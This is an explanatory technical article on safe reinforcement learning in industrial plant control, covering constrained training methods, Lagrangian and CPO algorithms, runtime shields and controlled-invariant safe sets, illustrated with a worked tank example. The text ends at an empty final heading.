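# Safe reinforcement learning in industrial control: shields, fallback controllers and their cost in performance

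## Learning controllers in an industrial plant

Safe reinforcement learning in industrial control is the study of how to let a learning program run physical equipment without pushing it past its limits. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, which may be a distillation column, a group of chillers or a small electricity grid. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score and adjusting. Agents already run some plants, and they can find savings that conventional controllers miss. Training alone, however, does not ensure that an agent will stay within the plant's limits, so engineers add an override, meaning any mechanism that changes or replaces the agent's action before it reaches the plant. Overrides sometimes block harmless actions, which can reduce performance.

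### The control system that an agent joins

The basic unit of industrial automation is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process. Loops can be nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another. Loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST.

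Most industrial loops use proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. The controller computes the error e, which is the setpoint minus the measurement, and sends the actuator the command

u = Kp · e + Ki · (sum of e over time) + Kd · (rate of change of e)

where Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers, the gains. The proportional term responds to the present error, but on its own it tends to settle a little away from the setpoint. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, and so removes that offset. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. For room heating, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a sense of the precision: an on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing by at least 1.1 °C, a controller with the first two terms holds it within 1.1 °C, and full PID can hold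 it within about 0.3 °C.

PID control is cheap and well understood, but its gains suit the plant as it was when they were tuned. In buildings, a technician raises the gain until the loop starts to oscillate, then reduces it to about half that value. The same gains may work badly as equipment ages and loads change.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how it will behave over a short period ahead. At every step, a computer searches for the sequence of moves that best meets the control objective within the stated limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. In chemical plants, MPC typically gives the PID loops their setpoints, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes. An advantage of MPC is that it includes the limits explicitly in the calculation. *Synthesis of Model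 Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that MPC can guarantee that the plant respects these limits, but the guarantee holds relative to a particular model. Somebody has to build that model, and the computer has to finish each optimisation before the next move is due.

On a large site, a distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the control loops. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers and collects data from them. The local controllers, often rugged industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), drive the actuators. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can change setpoints and other parameters. Dividing the work this way limits how much of the plant a single fault can affect.

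Hazardous plants have a second system, the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, for example by shutting a feed valve when a vessel is too full. Engineers call a fixed rule like this an interlock, though Blevins, Fisher and Gruhn, in *Process/Industrial Instruments and Controls Handbook, 5th Edition*, also use the word for the whole system. According to Emerson, a manufacturer of such equipment, the safety system has separate sensors, valves and logic and does no process control. This separation is meant to keep a failure of the ordinary control system from disabling the protection. According to NIST, some newer designs let the two systems exchange data, but the safety system must still meet the same standard.

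A learning agent belongs on the ordinary control side of this division. A working interlock may well prevent the accident that a bad agent would otherwise cause, but often by stopping production, so an agent that trips the interlock every week is not worth using. An override is meant to act earlier, while the plant is still running normally.

### How an agent learns, and where

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a set of numbers describing the plant, and picks an action. The plant then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. From a medium temperature, the action "high coolant" leads to a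 low temperature with 90 percent probability; in the other 10 percent of cases, a disturbance leaves the temperature unchanged. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

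G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, the agent will accept a loss now for a gain much later, which matters if, for example, it has to fill a heat store tonight to save on tomorrow's electricity.

Engineers have to include everything they want from the agent in the reward or enforce it some other way. A typical reward for a building is the negative sum of the energy bill and a penalty for every degree outside the comfort band. The relative weights of the two terms determine how much discomfort a given saving is worth. If a limit is enforced only through such a penalty, an agent that maximises the reward will cross the limit whenever the saving outweighs the penalty.

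The trained policy is usually a neural network. Evaluating it takes very little computation because nearly all the computation is done during training, whereas MPC must solve a new optimisation at every step. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists this low online computation as an attraction of reinforcement learning for process control, but in the same comparison rates its constraint handling as immature.

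To find out which actions earn the most reward, the agent has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot yet predict. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent takes the best action it knows with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. A bad random move does no harm in a video game, but on a live plant it may spoil a batch or overfill a vessel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about drones, which cannot crash thousands of times to learn.

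A new policy begins as random numbers, which adds to the difficulty caused by random moves. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) judge that learning from such a start on an industrial plant would take too much data to be practical. They propose first training the policy in a model of the process, perhaps after teaching the agent to imitate the existing controller, and then refining it on the real plant. The trade magazine Electronic Design describes a similar sequence in *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), where most industrial projects go from offline training in a digital twin (a simulation matched to one plant) through extensive validation to limited learning on the plant itself.

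An agent can also learn from historical records. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from logged data alone, without letting the agent experiment. The logs hold little evidence about actions that the old controller and the operators did not take, so the designers have to constrain the learned policy or let it explore after all.

A learning controller that outperforms the existing one in simulation can still do worse in the plant, as Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. At a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, their agent ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Its designers had calibrated the simulator on measurements from the plant, and over two days the simulated energy totals came within 6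 percent of the measured ones for electricity and 5 percent for gas. In 90 simulated days, operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour with the agent and 8.8 with the existing rule-based controller. In three days on the real network, they were 8.6 cents with the agent and 8.3 with the old controller, and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 degrees with the agent, compared with 1.1 degrees with the old controller.

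The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the cost difference is weak evidence. The temperature shortfall is stronger evidence. At least one other agent, however, has kept its advantage outside the simulator. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an experiment by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained an agent on a much simpler thermal model of a real building. Over a two-month cooling season, the agent improved temperature control by 68 percent over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

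### How much the agent controls

An agent can attach to the control system at several points, and the choice decides how directly a bad action reaches the equipment.

The agent has the least authority when it only tunes a conventional controller. It observes how a PID loop responds and adjusts the gains, while the PID controller continues to move the valve. Electronic Design presents this as the practical option for existing sites because it lowers the risk and preserves safety certifications. Badly chosen gains can still make a loop oscillate. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues propose restricting the agent to gains that keep the loop stable. Retuning is useful when the plant itself changes. In a case study of a chemical reactor whose catalyst lost or regained activity, PID controllers with fixed gains missed their concentration targets badly, and the agent's continual retuning removed the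 lasting errors.

An agent that chooses setpoints can influence more of the plant. It decides what temperature or flow the control loops should hold, and the loops move the valves. It can act every few minutes while the loops run much faster, and engineers can restrict its choices to a permitted band. In one simulated office building, an agent that set the temperature of the heating water saved 5 to 12 percent of the heating energy. The Darmstadt agent is mostly of this type, though it also switches units on and off. Its record shows that individually permitted setpoints can together result in poor operation.

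Full authority means that the agent moves valves or changes motor speeds directly, with no PID controller in between. According to Electronic Design, this is rarely acceptable where safety is critical. Even when an agent has full authority, engineers seldom remove every layer of control below it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues discuss an energy-storage system in which a low-level controller adapts each of the agent's commands to the limits of the storage. The limits hold, but the corrections gave the agent too little feedback during training, so the designers also added penalties to the reward.

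An override can be placed at two points between the agent and the actuator. The second line of defence is the safety instrumented system, which works independently of the first.

```
sensors → agent → [A] → PID controller → [B] → valve → plant → (back to sensors)

separate sensors → interlock logic → separate shut-off valve → plant
```

The override checks a gain or a setpoint at A, before the PID controller receives it, and the command to the valve at B. When the agent moves the valve directly, there is no PID controller between A and B, so they are the same point.

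The Darmstadt network has its override at A. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C during production, the PLC hands control back to the old rules until the temperature returns to that range. An example of an override at B is an air-handling unit whose agent controls the airflow directly, with fixed logic that overrules any action that would push carbon dioxide in the room above 1,000 parts per million. An override can also adjust the agent's action instead of replacing it entirely. *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control* (Bhattacharyya, 2024) applies a weighted sum of the agent's action and a conventional controller's action, shifts the weight according to how well each has been performing, and demonstrates the scheme on a model of a fuel-cell plant.

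### A tank as a worked example

A single tank is enough to show how overrides behave, and small enough to calculate by hand. Its level h is a percentage, with the safety limit at 100 and the brim at 105. The net inflow v, meaning what runs in minus what runs out, lies between −3 and 3 points a minute. Each minute the agent picks a change a of −1, 0 or +1 that keeps v within that range, and the level then moves by the new inflow:

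new v = v + a
new h = h + new v

The state is the pair (h, v), and the agent has full control over the flow. Only the upper limit matters, because a low level does no harm.

The reward per minute equals the tank level. Holding the tank at 60 for an hour yields a total reward of 3,600, and holding it at 95 yields 5,700. The reward doesn't account for the limit, so a level of 103 gives more reward than 99, and an agent that optimizes only this reward has an incentive to exceed the limit.

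Suppose the level h is 90 and the inflow v is 2. If the agent adds 1 to the inflow, the inflow becomes 3 and the level rises to 93. If it changes nothing, the level rises to 92. If it subtracts 1, the inflow falls to 1 and the level still rises to 91. The inflow carries over from one minute to the next, so whether a state is safe depends on v as well as h.

Exploration looks alarming even in a plant this simple. An agent that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. With ε at 5 percent, about 72 of them are random, and roughly a third of those raise the inflow regardless of how full the tank is.

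## What "safe" can mean, and what constrained training guarantees

For the tank, "safe" could mean that the level spends little time above the limit on average, that it crosses the limit in only a few runs, or that it never crosses the limit. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, most of them variants of these three.

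### Three requirements

The definitions divide operation into runs, each an hour long in the tank example, and use a cost c to score how unsafe each step is. For example, c could be 1 for a minute above 100 and 0 for any other minute.

A budget on expected total cost limits the average over many runs:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E is the average over all runs the policy could produce, T is the number of steps in a run, and d is the budget. A single run may exceed the budget if enough others stay below it.

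A bound on the probability of violation, or joint chance constraint, counts runs instead of adding up costs:

P(the plant is in an unsafe state at some step of the run) ≤ p

With p = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred may contain a violation, however long or severe it is.

The strictest requirement is that no run contains a violation:

P(the plant is never in an unsafe state) = 1

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition of safety for systems where a single failure would be catastrophic, because a budget that holds only in expectation can still permit rare disasters.

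Suppose the budget for expected cost is 0.1 per run. One agent lets the level rise just over the limit in one run in ten, at a cost of 1 each time. Another never does that but overflows the tank in one run in a thousand, at a cost of 100. Both agents have an expected cost of 0.1 per run, so both meet the budget.

| Requirement | Small breach (cost 1) in 1 run in 10 | Overflow (cost 100) in 1 run in 1,000 |
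|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 0.1 | met | met |
| Violation in at most 1 run in 100 | broken | met |
| No violation in any run | broken | broken |

With hour-long runs around the clock, the second agent floods the floor about every six weeks. It still meets the probability bound, while the agent with the small breaches fails it, because the bound ignores severity. One remedy is to set a separate, much lower limit on the probability of an overflow, but an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without an overflow to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

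A limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. If every unsafe step costs 1, the expected cost is at least as large as the probability of a violation, since a run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. An expected budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.01. However, a violation probability below 0.01 does not guarantee that the expected cost stays within that budget. With one-minute steps, an agent that crosses the limit in one run in a thousand, but then stays above it for 50 minutes, has an expected cost of 0.05. Designers often accept the stricter expected-cost requirement because learning algorithms handle sums of costs far more easily than the probability of a violation over a whole run. At a budget of exactly zero, as Oh and colleagues note, the expected-cost requirement is the same as requiring no violations, because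 costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run costs nothing.

Any of these requirements can apply to the finished policy alone, or also to every policy the agent tries during training. In Wachi and colleagues' overview, methods for expected budgets mostly guarantee safety only after training has converged, if at all, while methods with a limit at every step usually cover training too. Violations during training do no damage if the agent learns only in a simulator and engineers then freeze its policy, but an agent that keeps learning on the live plant needs a guarantee that also covers training.

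### Constrained MDPs and the trouble with a fixed penalty

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, adds a cost and a budget to the ordinary learning problem:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

The same discount factor usually applies to rewards and costs. This simplifies the mathematics but gives late violations little weight. With γ = 0.99 and one step a minute, a violation eight hours into a run counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one.

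The simplest way to handle the cost is to subtract it from the reward, so that the agent trains on r − λc, where λ is a fixed penalty. To see the effect of λ, suppose random surges disturb the tank and the agent only picks a target level. The figures are invented and leave out discounting.

| Target level | Reward per run | Expected minutes above 100 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5,940 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 5,700 | 0.06 |
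| 90 | 5,400 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.1 minutes per run, 95 is the best of the three targets. If the penalty is below about 211, the agent still chooses 99, because the extra 240 points of reward outweigh the penalty for 1.14 more minutes over the limit. If the penalty is above 5,000, the agent chooses 90 and gives up 300 points to avoid a risk that the budget allows. Both thresholds depend on the surges, which the engineer may not know in advance.

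The usable range of penalties can be much narrower. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone smaller than that circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a range of fixed penalties on five simulated tasks. The largest penalty that kept the return above 75 percent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task and 30 in two others.

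A well-chosen fixed penalty can work. When Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), one such penalty matched their own constrained method in both safety and performance. But the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and they found no clear way to choose it beforehand.

### The Lagrangian method

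The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The penalty is now called the multiplier, and it usually starts at zero. The agent trains for a while on r − λc, the algorithm measures the average cost per run, and then it updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d))

where α sets the speed of adjustment. While the average cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and violations become more expensive. When the cost falls below the budget, λ comes down again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

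With α = 50 and the three tank targets, an agent that adapts completely between updates aims for 99 when λ = 0. Its cost is then 1.2 per run, which is 1.1 over budget, so each update raises λ by 55. After four updates λ is 220, and the agent switches to 95. The average cost is now 0.04 under budget, so each update lowers λ by 2. Five updates later λ is 210, just below the switching point, and the agent goes back to 99. From then on it returns to this riskier target about once every 28 updates.

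The cost averaged over the rounds matches the budget. In the exact solution of this constrained MDP, the agent chooses its target at random, aiming for 99 in about 3.5 percent of runs and for 95 in the rest. A limit on expected cost allows the average to reach the budget, so an agent that maximises reward will use the whole budget if doing so increases reward.

Real agents adapt slowly, so the swings are larger. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation by analogy with PID control. The multiplier accumulates past excess just as a PID controller's integral term accumulates past error, and a controller with only an integral term tends to overshoot. They add the two missing terms, one for the present excess and one for its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian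 Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the multiplier rule but add a correction to the policy update whenever the cost is over budget. The correction is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy.

In theory, the basic method's final policy satisfies the budget if the policy and multiplier converge, but *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) stresses that there is no guarantee for the policies produced during training.

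In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) at Argonne National Laboratory applied the method to a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The agent chose the power level, aiming to follow demand while keeping two temperatures in the secondary circuit within limits, and PID controllers carried out its commands. The researchers wanted to bound the probability of violation but used the stricter expected budget instead. To prevent oscillation, they allowed the multipliers to rise but never to fall, so a multiplier that rises too high stays too high.

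| Penalty during training | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

The learned multiplier did best, although a fixed penalty of 0.4 came close in both violations and overall score. The multiplier's main benefit was that designers didn't have to search for a good penalty. The remaining violation rate of 0.15 percent is also a poor measure of the original requirement, which concerned whole runs. It amounts to about three steps in a run of 2,250, and if the violations were spread evenly across runs, no run would be free of them.

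Any guarantee from a constrained method applies only to the process the agent trained on. Sun and colleagues trained their agent on a fast approximation because one run of the full simulator takes days. When they moved a retrained version to the full simulator, it followed demand until a temperature neared its limit. Its commands then began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant, despite a cap on how fast they could change. They suspect that the approximation, built only from smooth power changes, missed how sharply the reactor responds to abrupt ones.

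### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. It carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. Each update goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how a small change in the policy's parameters would alter the expected reward and the expected cost.
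3. Find the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, subject to two conditions: the predicted cost must stay within the budget, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The permitted distance δ defines a "trust region" in which the estimates should still be reliable.
4. Check the proposed change against the recorded data, and shorten the step until the estimated cost fits the budget.
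5. If no change inside the trust region can meet the budget, ignore the reward for this update and reduce the cost as fast as possible.

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that provably keeps every policy within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO takes larger steps, and for these they proved a weaker result:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × m / (1 − γ)²

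Here m is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times m. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once m exceeds about 0.07. The proof also assumes that step 3 is solved exactly, whereas the software uses approximations and a finite sample. This may be why reviewers disagree about CPO. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits it with maintaining safety throughout training, while Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for it.

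CPO did better in the original experiments than its bound guarantees. It held the cost close to the limit in all the simulated robot tasks, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update repeatedly overshot or undershot the limit. In one task, the Lagrangian agent looked safe for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run, the multiplier needed to enforce the limit rose faster than the update rule could follow, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced the return.

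Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This removed almost all of the remaining excess.

### What remains after finite training

Independent comparisons show worse results. Belouadah and colleagues trained twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems, with a cost limit of 25 per run. Over the last 100 rounds of training, CPO exceeded the limit in at least four tasks, with a worst cost of 33.3. PPO-Lagrangian, the standard Lagrangian method, exceeded it in four, with a worst cost of 30.5. The team's own method stayed below the limit in all nine. But the benchmark counts a robot that incurs a cost of 24 in every run as a success, and few plant operators would call that safe.

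Training can take a long time to get within the budget. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO needed roughly 1.5 million training steps to satisfy the constraints of a simulated navigation problem. At one decision a minute, that many steps would take nearly three years, with the tank operating over budget throughout.

Mestres and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for the training period. If the first policy is safe, with high probability every later policy exceeds its constraint by no more than a small margin. The margin shrinks as the algorithm collects more runs before each update, and designers can offset it by tightening the constraint in advance. However, the number of runs required grows with the number of parameters in the policy. By their formula, a small network of 10,000 parameters needs about 35 million runs per update, given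 a tolerance of 0.1, a failure probability of one in a thousand per update and gradient estimates no larger than 1 in any component.

Their experiments, which ran trained policies on a real humanoid robot and a small drone, did not meet this condition. Violations were rarer than the theory predicts, which is encouraging, but the evidence for safety comes from these measurements, not from the theorem.

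### Turning a budget into a limit at every step

Constrained training shapes the policy and then leaves it to act unchecked. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield, from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, enforces a budget while the agent is running. Before each action it calculates how much cost the action may incur:

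threshold = (budget − cost so far) / (steps remaining) × g

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when conditions look riskier, for example in dense traffic. If the estimated cost of the agent's action is within the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a fallback action replaces it.

With a budget of 6 for 60 steps and g = 1, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the agent incurs a cost of only 0.05 per step, after 30 steps it has 4.5 left for the remaining 30, and the threshold is 0.15. As long as every action passes the test, the budget part of the formula can only stay the same or loosen, because no action may use more than its share. Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening when costs accumulate, but any tightening has to come from g or from costs that turn out higher than estimated.

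This budget applies to each run, which is stricter than limiting the average. The two agents each have an expected cost of 0.1, but a single run costs 0, 1 or 100, so a shield with a budget of 0.1 would have to block the small breach as well as the overflow. The scheme suits costs that build up gradually, such as time spent close to another vehicle.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks, each under four levels of changing traffic, on a policy trained without safety constraints. The average collision rate fell from 8.2 to 0.7 percent, but the gains were uneven. In the merging task, the rate fell from 10 to 0.05 percent in steady traffic, but only from 2.5 to 2.0 percent when traffic changed most, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Tomashevskiy compared the shielded policy only with the same policy unshielded, so the experiment does not show whether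 the budget formula works better than a fixed threshold. Tomashevskiy also did not report how much the shield reduced driving performance.

One of the method's three theorems bounds the loss in performance by ηΔ/(1 − γ), where η is the largest probability of an intervention at any step and Δ is the largest immediate loss of reward from an intervention. The proof includes only those immediate losses, but in the tank, a single cut in the inflow lowers the level, and hence the reward, for many minutes.

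Under another theorem, the total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. An agent that incurs little cost breaks this condition because its thresholds grow, but its total cost still stays within the budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that a run stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget, and the shield's test is at least that strict.

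Both this result and the remaining theorem, which guarantees that every executed action stays within its threshold, assume that an acceptable fallback action always exists. This assumption fails in the tank when the level is 99 and the inflow is 3. Even the strongest correction only reduces the inflow to 2, which raises the level to 101, so every available action crosses the limit. An override that checks only the next step's cost detects this a minute too late to prevent it.

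## Safe sets and shields

At level 98 with an inflow of 3, the agent can still pass a check that looks one minute ahead, because cutting the inflow to 2 brings the level to the limit of 100. A minute later, the strongest cut leaves an inflow of 1, and the level reaches 101. The first state was within the limit, but no action from there could have prevented the later violation, so an override needs a record of the states from which the agent can still stay within the limit.

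### States that are already lost

Control engineers describe the states that are not lost by means of a controlled-invariant set. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, define it as a set R of states within the limits with this property:

for every state x in R, some action u leads to a next state that is also in R

Every state that follows has the same property, so a controller that always picks such an action can keep the plant in R forever.

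A controlled-invariant set can be far too small to be useful. In the tank, the states with a level of at most 90 and an inflow of zero or less form such a set, because a controller can always keep the inflow from becoming positive. But an override that confined the agent to this set would never let the level rise.

The union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because any action that keeps the plant inside one of the sets also keeps it inside the union. The union of all such sets is the largest one, called the maximal safe set. From any state outside it, the plant will eventually cross a limit whatever the controller does. The set of states from which a given fallback controller can recover is usually smaller.

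Given a safe set, an action is safe in a particular state if the next state lies in the set. The override looks only one step ahead, because the set already accounts for everything later. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) stress that a simple local test gives a guarantee for the whole run. With the maximal safe set, the test also never blocks an agent that would have stayed within the limits.

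Real plants are subject to disturbances, so the definition needs another condition. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a set as robustly controlled-invariant if each state in it has a single action that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance in a stated range. The same action must work for the whole range because the controller chooses it before the disturbance arrives.

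### Computing the tank's safe set

The maximal safe set of a plant with finitely many states and actions comes from working backwards:

1. Start with all states within the limits.
2. Remove every state from which no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

If the tank's level takes whole values from 0 to 100, the seven possible inflows give 707 states within the limit. The first round removes level 100 with an inflow of 2, and levels 99 and 100 with an inflow of 3, because the tank goes over the limit in the next minute even with the strongest cut. The second round removes level 98 with an inflow of 3, because the only action there that avoids an immediate violation leads to level 100 with an inflow of 2, which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so 703 states remain.

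Adding up the unavoidable rise gives the same answer. If the inflow starts at 3, the strongest cuts reduce it to 2, then 1, then 0. The level still rises by 3 points, so it must start at 97 or lower.

If a surge can add as much as 1 point to the level in any minute, the worst case from an inflow of 3 is a rise of 3 points, then 2, then 1, for a total of 6. The backward computation then takes three rounds and removes ten states.

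| Inflow v | Highest safe level, no disturbance | Highest safe level, surges of up to 1 point a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 94 |
| 2 | 99 | 97 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0 or less | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the level is 95 and the inflow is 2. This state is safe in both versions, but the safe actions differ.

| Action | Next state without a surge | Allowed if there are no disturbances? | Allowed if surges can occur? |
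|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the inflow | level 98, inflow 3 | no, the ceiling is 97 | no |
| Hold the inflow | level 97, inflow 2 | yes, the ceiling is 99 | no, a surge could bring the level to 98 and the ceiling is 97 |
| Cut the inflow | level 96, inflow 1 | yes | yes, the level is at most 97 and the ceiling is 99 |

Allowing for surges reduces the reward even when none occur. Under the stricter rules, an agent can hold the tank at 99 but not at 100, where a surge would take it over the limit. The reward equals the level, so the loss is 1 percent. Designing for a larger surge gives more protection but increases the loss.

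### From a specification to a shield

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events, such as how long a valve must stay open, and can't be expressed as a limit on the present measurements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) handle such rules with a shield, which they compute from a discrete model of the plant and a logical statement of what must never happen. The idea of a shield came from earlier work on software that responds continuously to its inputs.

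The running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and consumers draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must not overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each move. The method turns these requirements into a shield in five steps.

1. The designers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
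2. An algorithm translates the rules into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. Here the automaton keeps track of how long ago the valve moved.
3. The designers supply a coarse model of the plant, which has to allow everything the real plant might do.
4. The algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game with two players. The environment picks the next water level from those the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The hot-water game has 602 states.
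5. Working backwards as in the previous calculation, the algorithm finds the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are sure to keep the game in this region.

The winning region is the maximal safe set of the combined system. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) notes that the time needed to compute this region grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

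The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that were not in the specification. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres and raise the level from 93 to 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never lets the agent break the rules, and that it blocks an action only if some plant that fits the model could break them afterwards. The shield may still block safe actions, because the model may allow for much worse behaviour than the real plant can produce. If consumers in fact always drew at least half a litre a second, opening the valve at 94 would add at most 4.5 litres and would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

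Both proofs assume that the plant never does anything the model excludes. In the game, any such event counts as a win for the controller, because the designers assumed it would not occur. After such an event, a shield built exactly this way will allow every action.

### Masking actions or correcting them

A shield can restrict the agent's choice beforehand or correct it afterwards. With the tank at level 95, an inflow of 2 and no disturbances, a preemptive shield offers the agent only two actions, holding the inflow or cutting it. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely, but replaces an attempt to raise the inflow with one of the other two actions.

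Preemptive shielding, also called masking, lets the agent choose among the safe actions, since it can estimate better than the shield which one will bring the most reward. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues mention that several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-posed shielding works with any agent, including one that is already trained and fixed.

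Correction complicates learning, however. Suppose the agent selects more inflow, the shield keeps the inflow unchanged instead, and the resulting reward is 97. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring the rejected action. The agent can receive a penalty, which discourages the action but doesn't rule it out, or it can receive the reward for the replacement action, which doesn't discourage the rejected one. With either choice, the shield has to stay in place after training. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that was carried out, so that the agent learns the true effect of each action.

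To give the agent more influence over the final action, Alshiekh and colleagues also let it rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the best route. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse route. All these agents had the same safe actions available, so the difference came from how the corrections affected learning.

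Shielding helped in most of the other experiments. Computing the shield for the hot-water tank took less than a second. Agents eventually learned an optimal policy with or without it, but the shielded ones did so considerably sooner because they never tried actions that lead to an overflow. In an underwater video game, the shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged. These problems are small, and the researchers knew their models exactly or could write them down easily.

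In theory, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes will also converge with a shield, provided that the shield responds in the same way throughout training and the agent can observe the shield's internal state. In the hot-water example, the agent would need to know how long ago the valve moved, because the allowed actions depend on that time.

### When some risk is unavoidable

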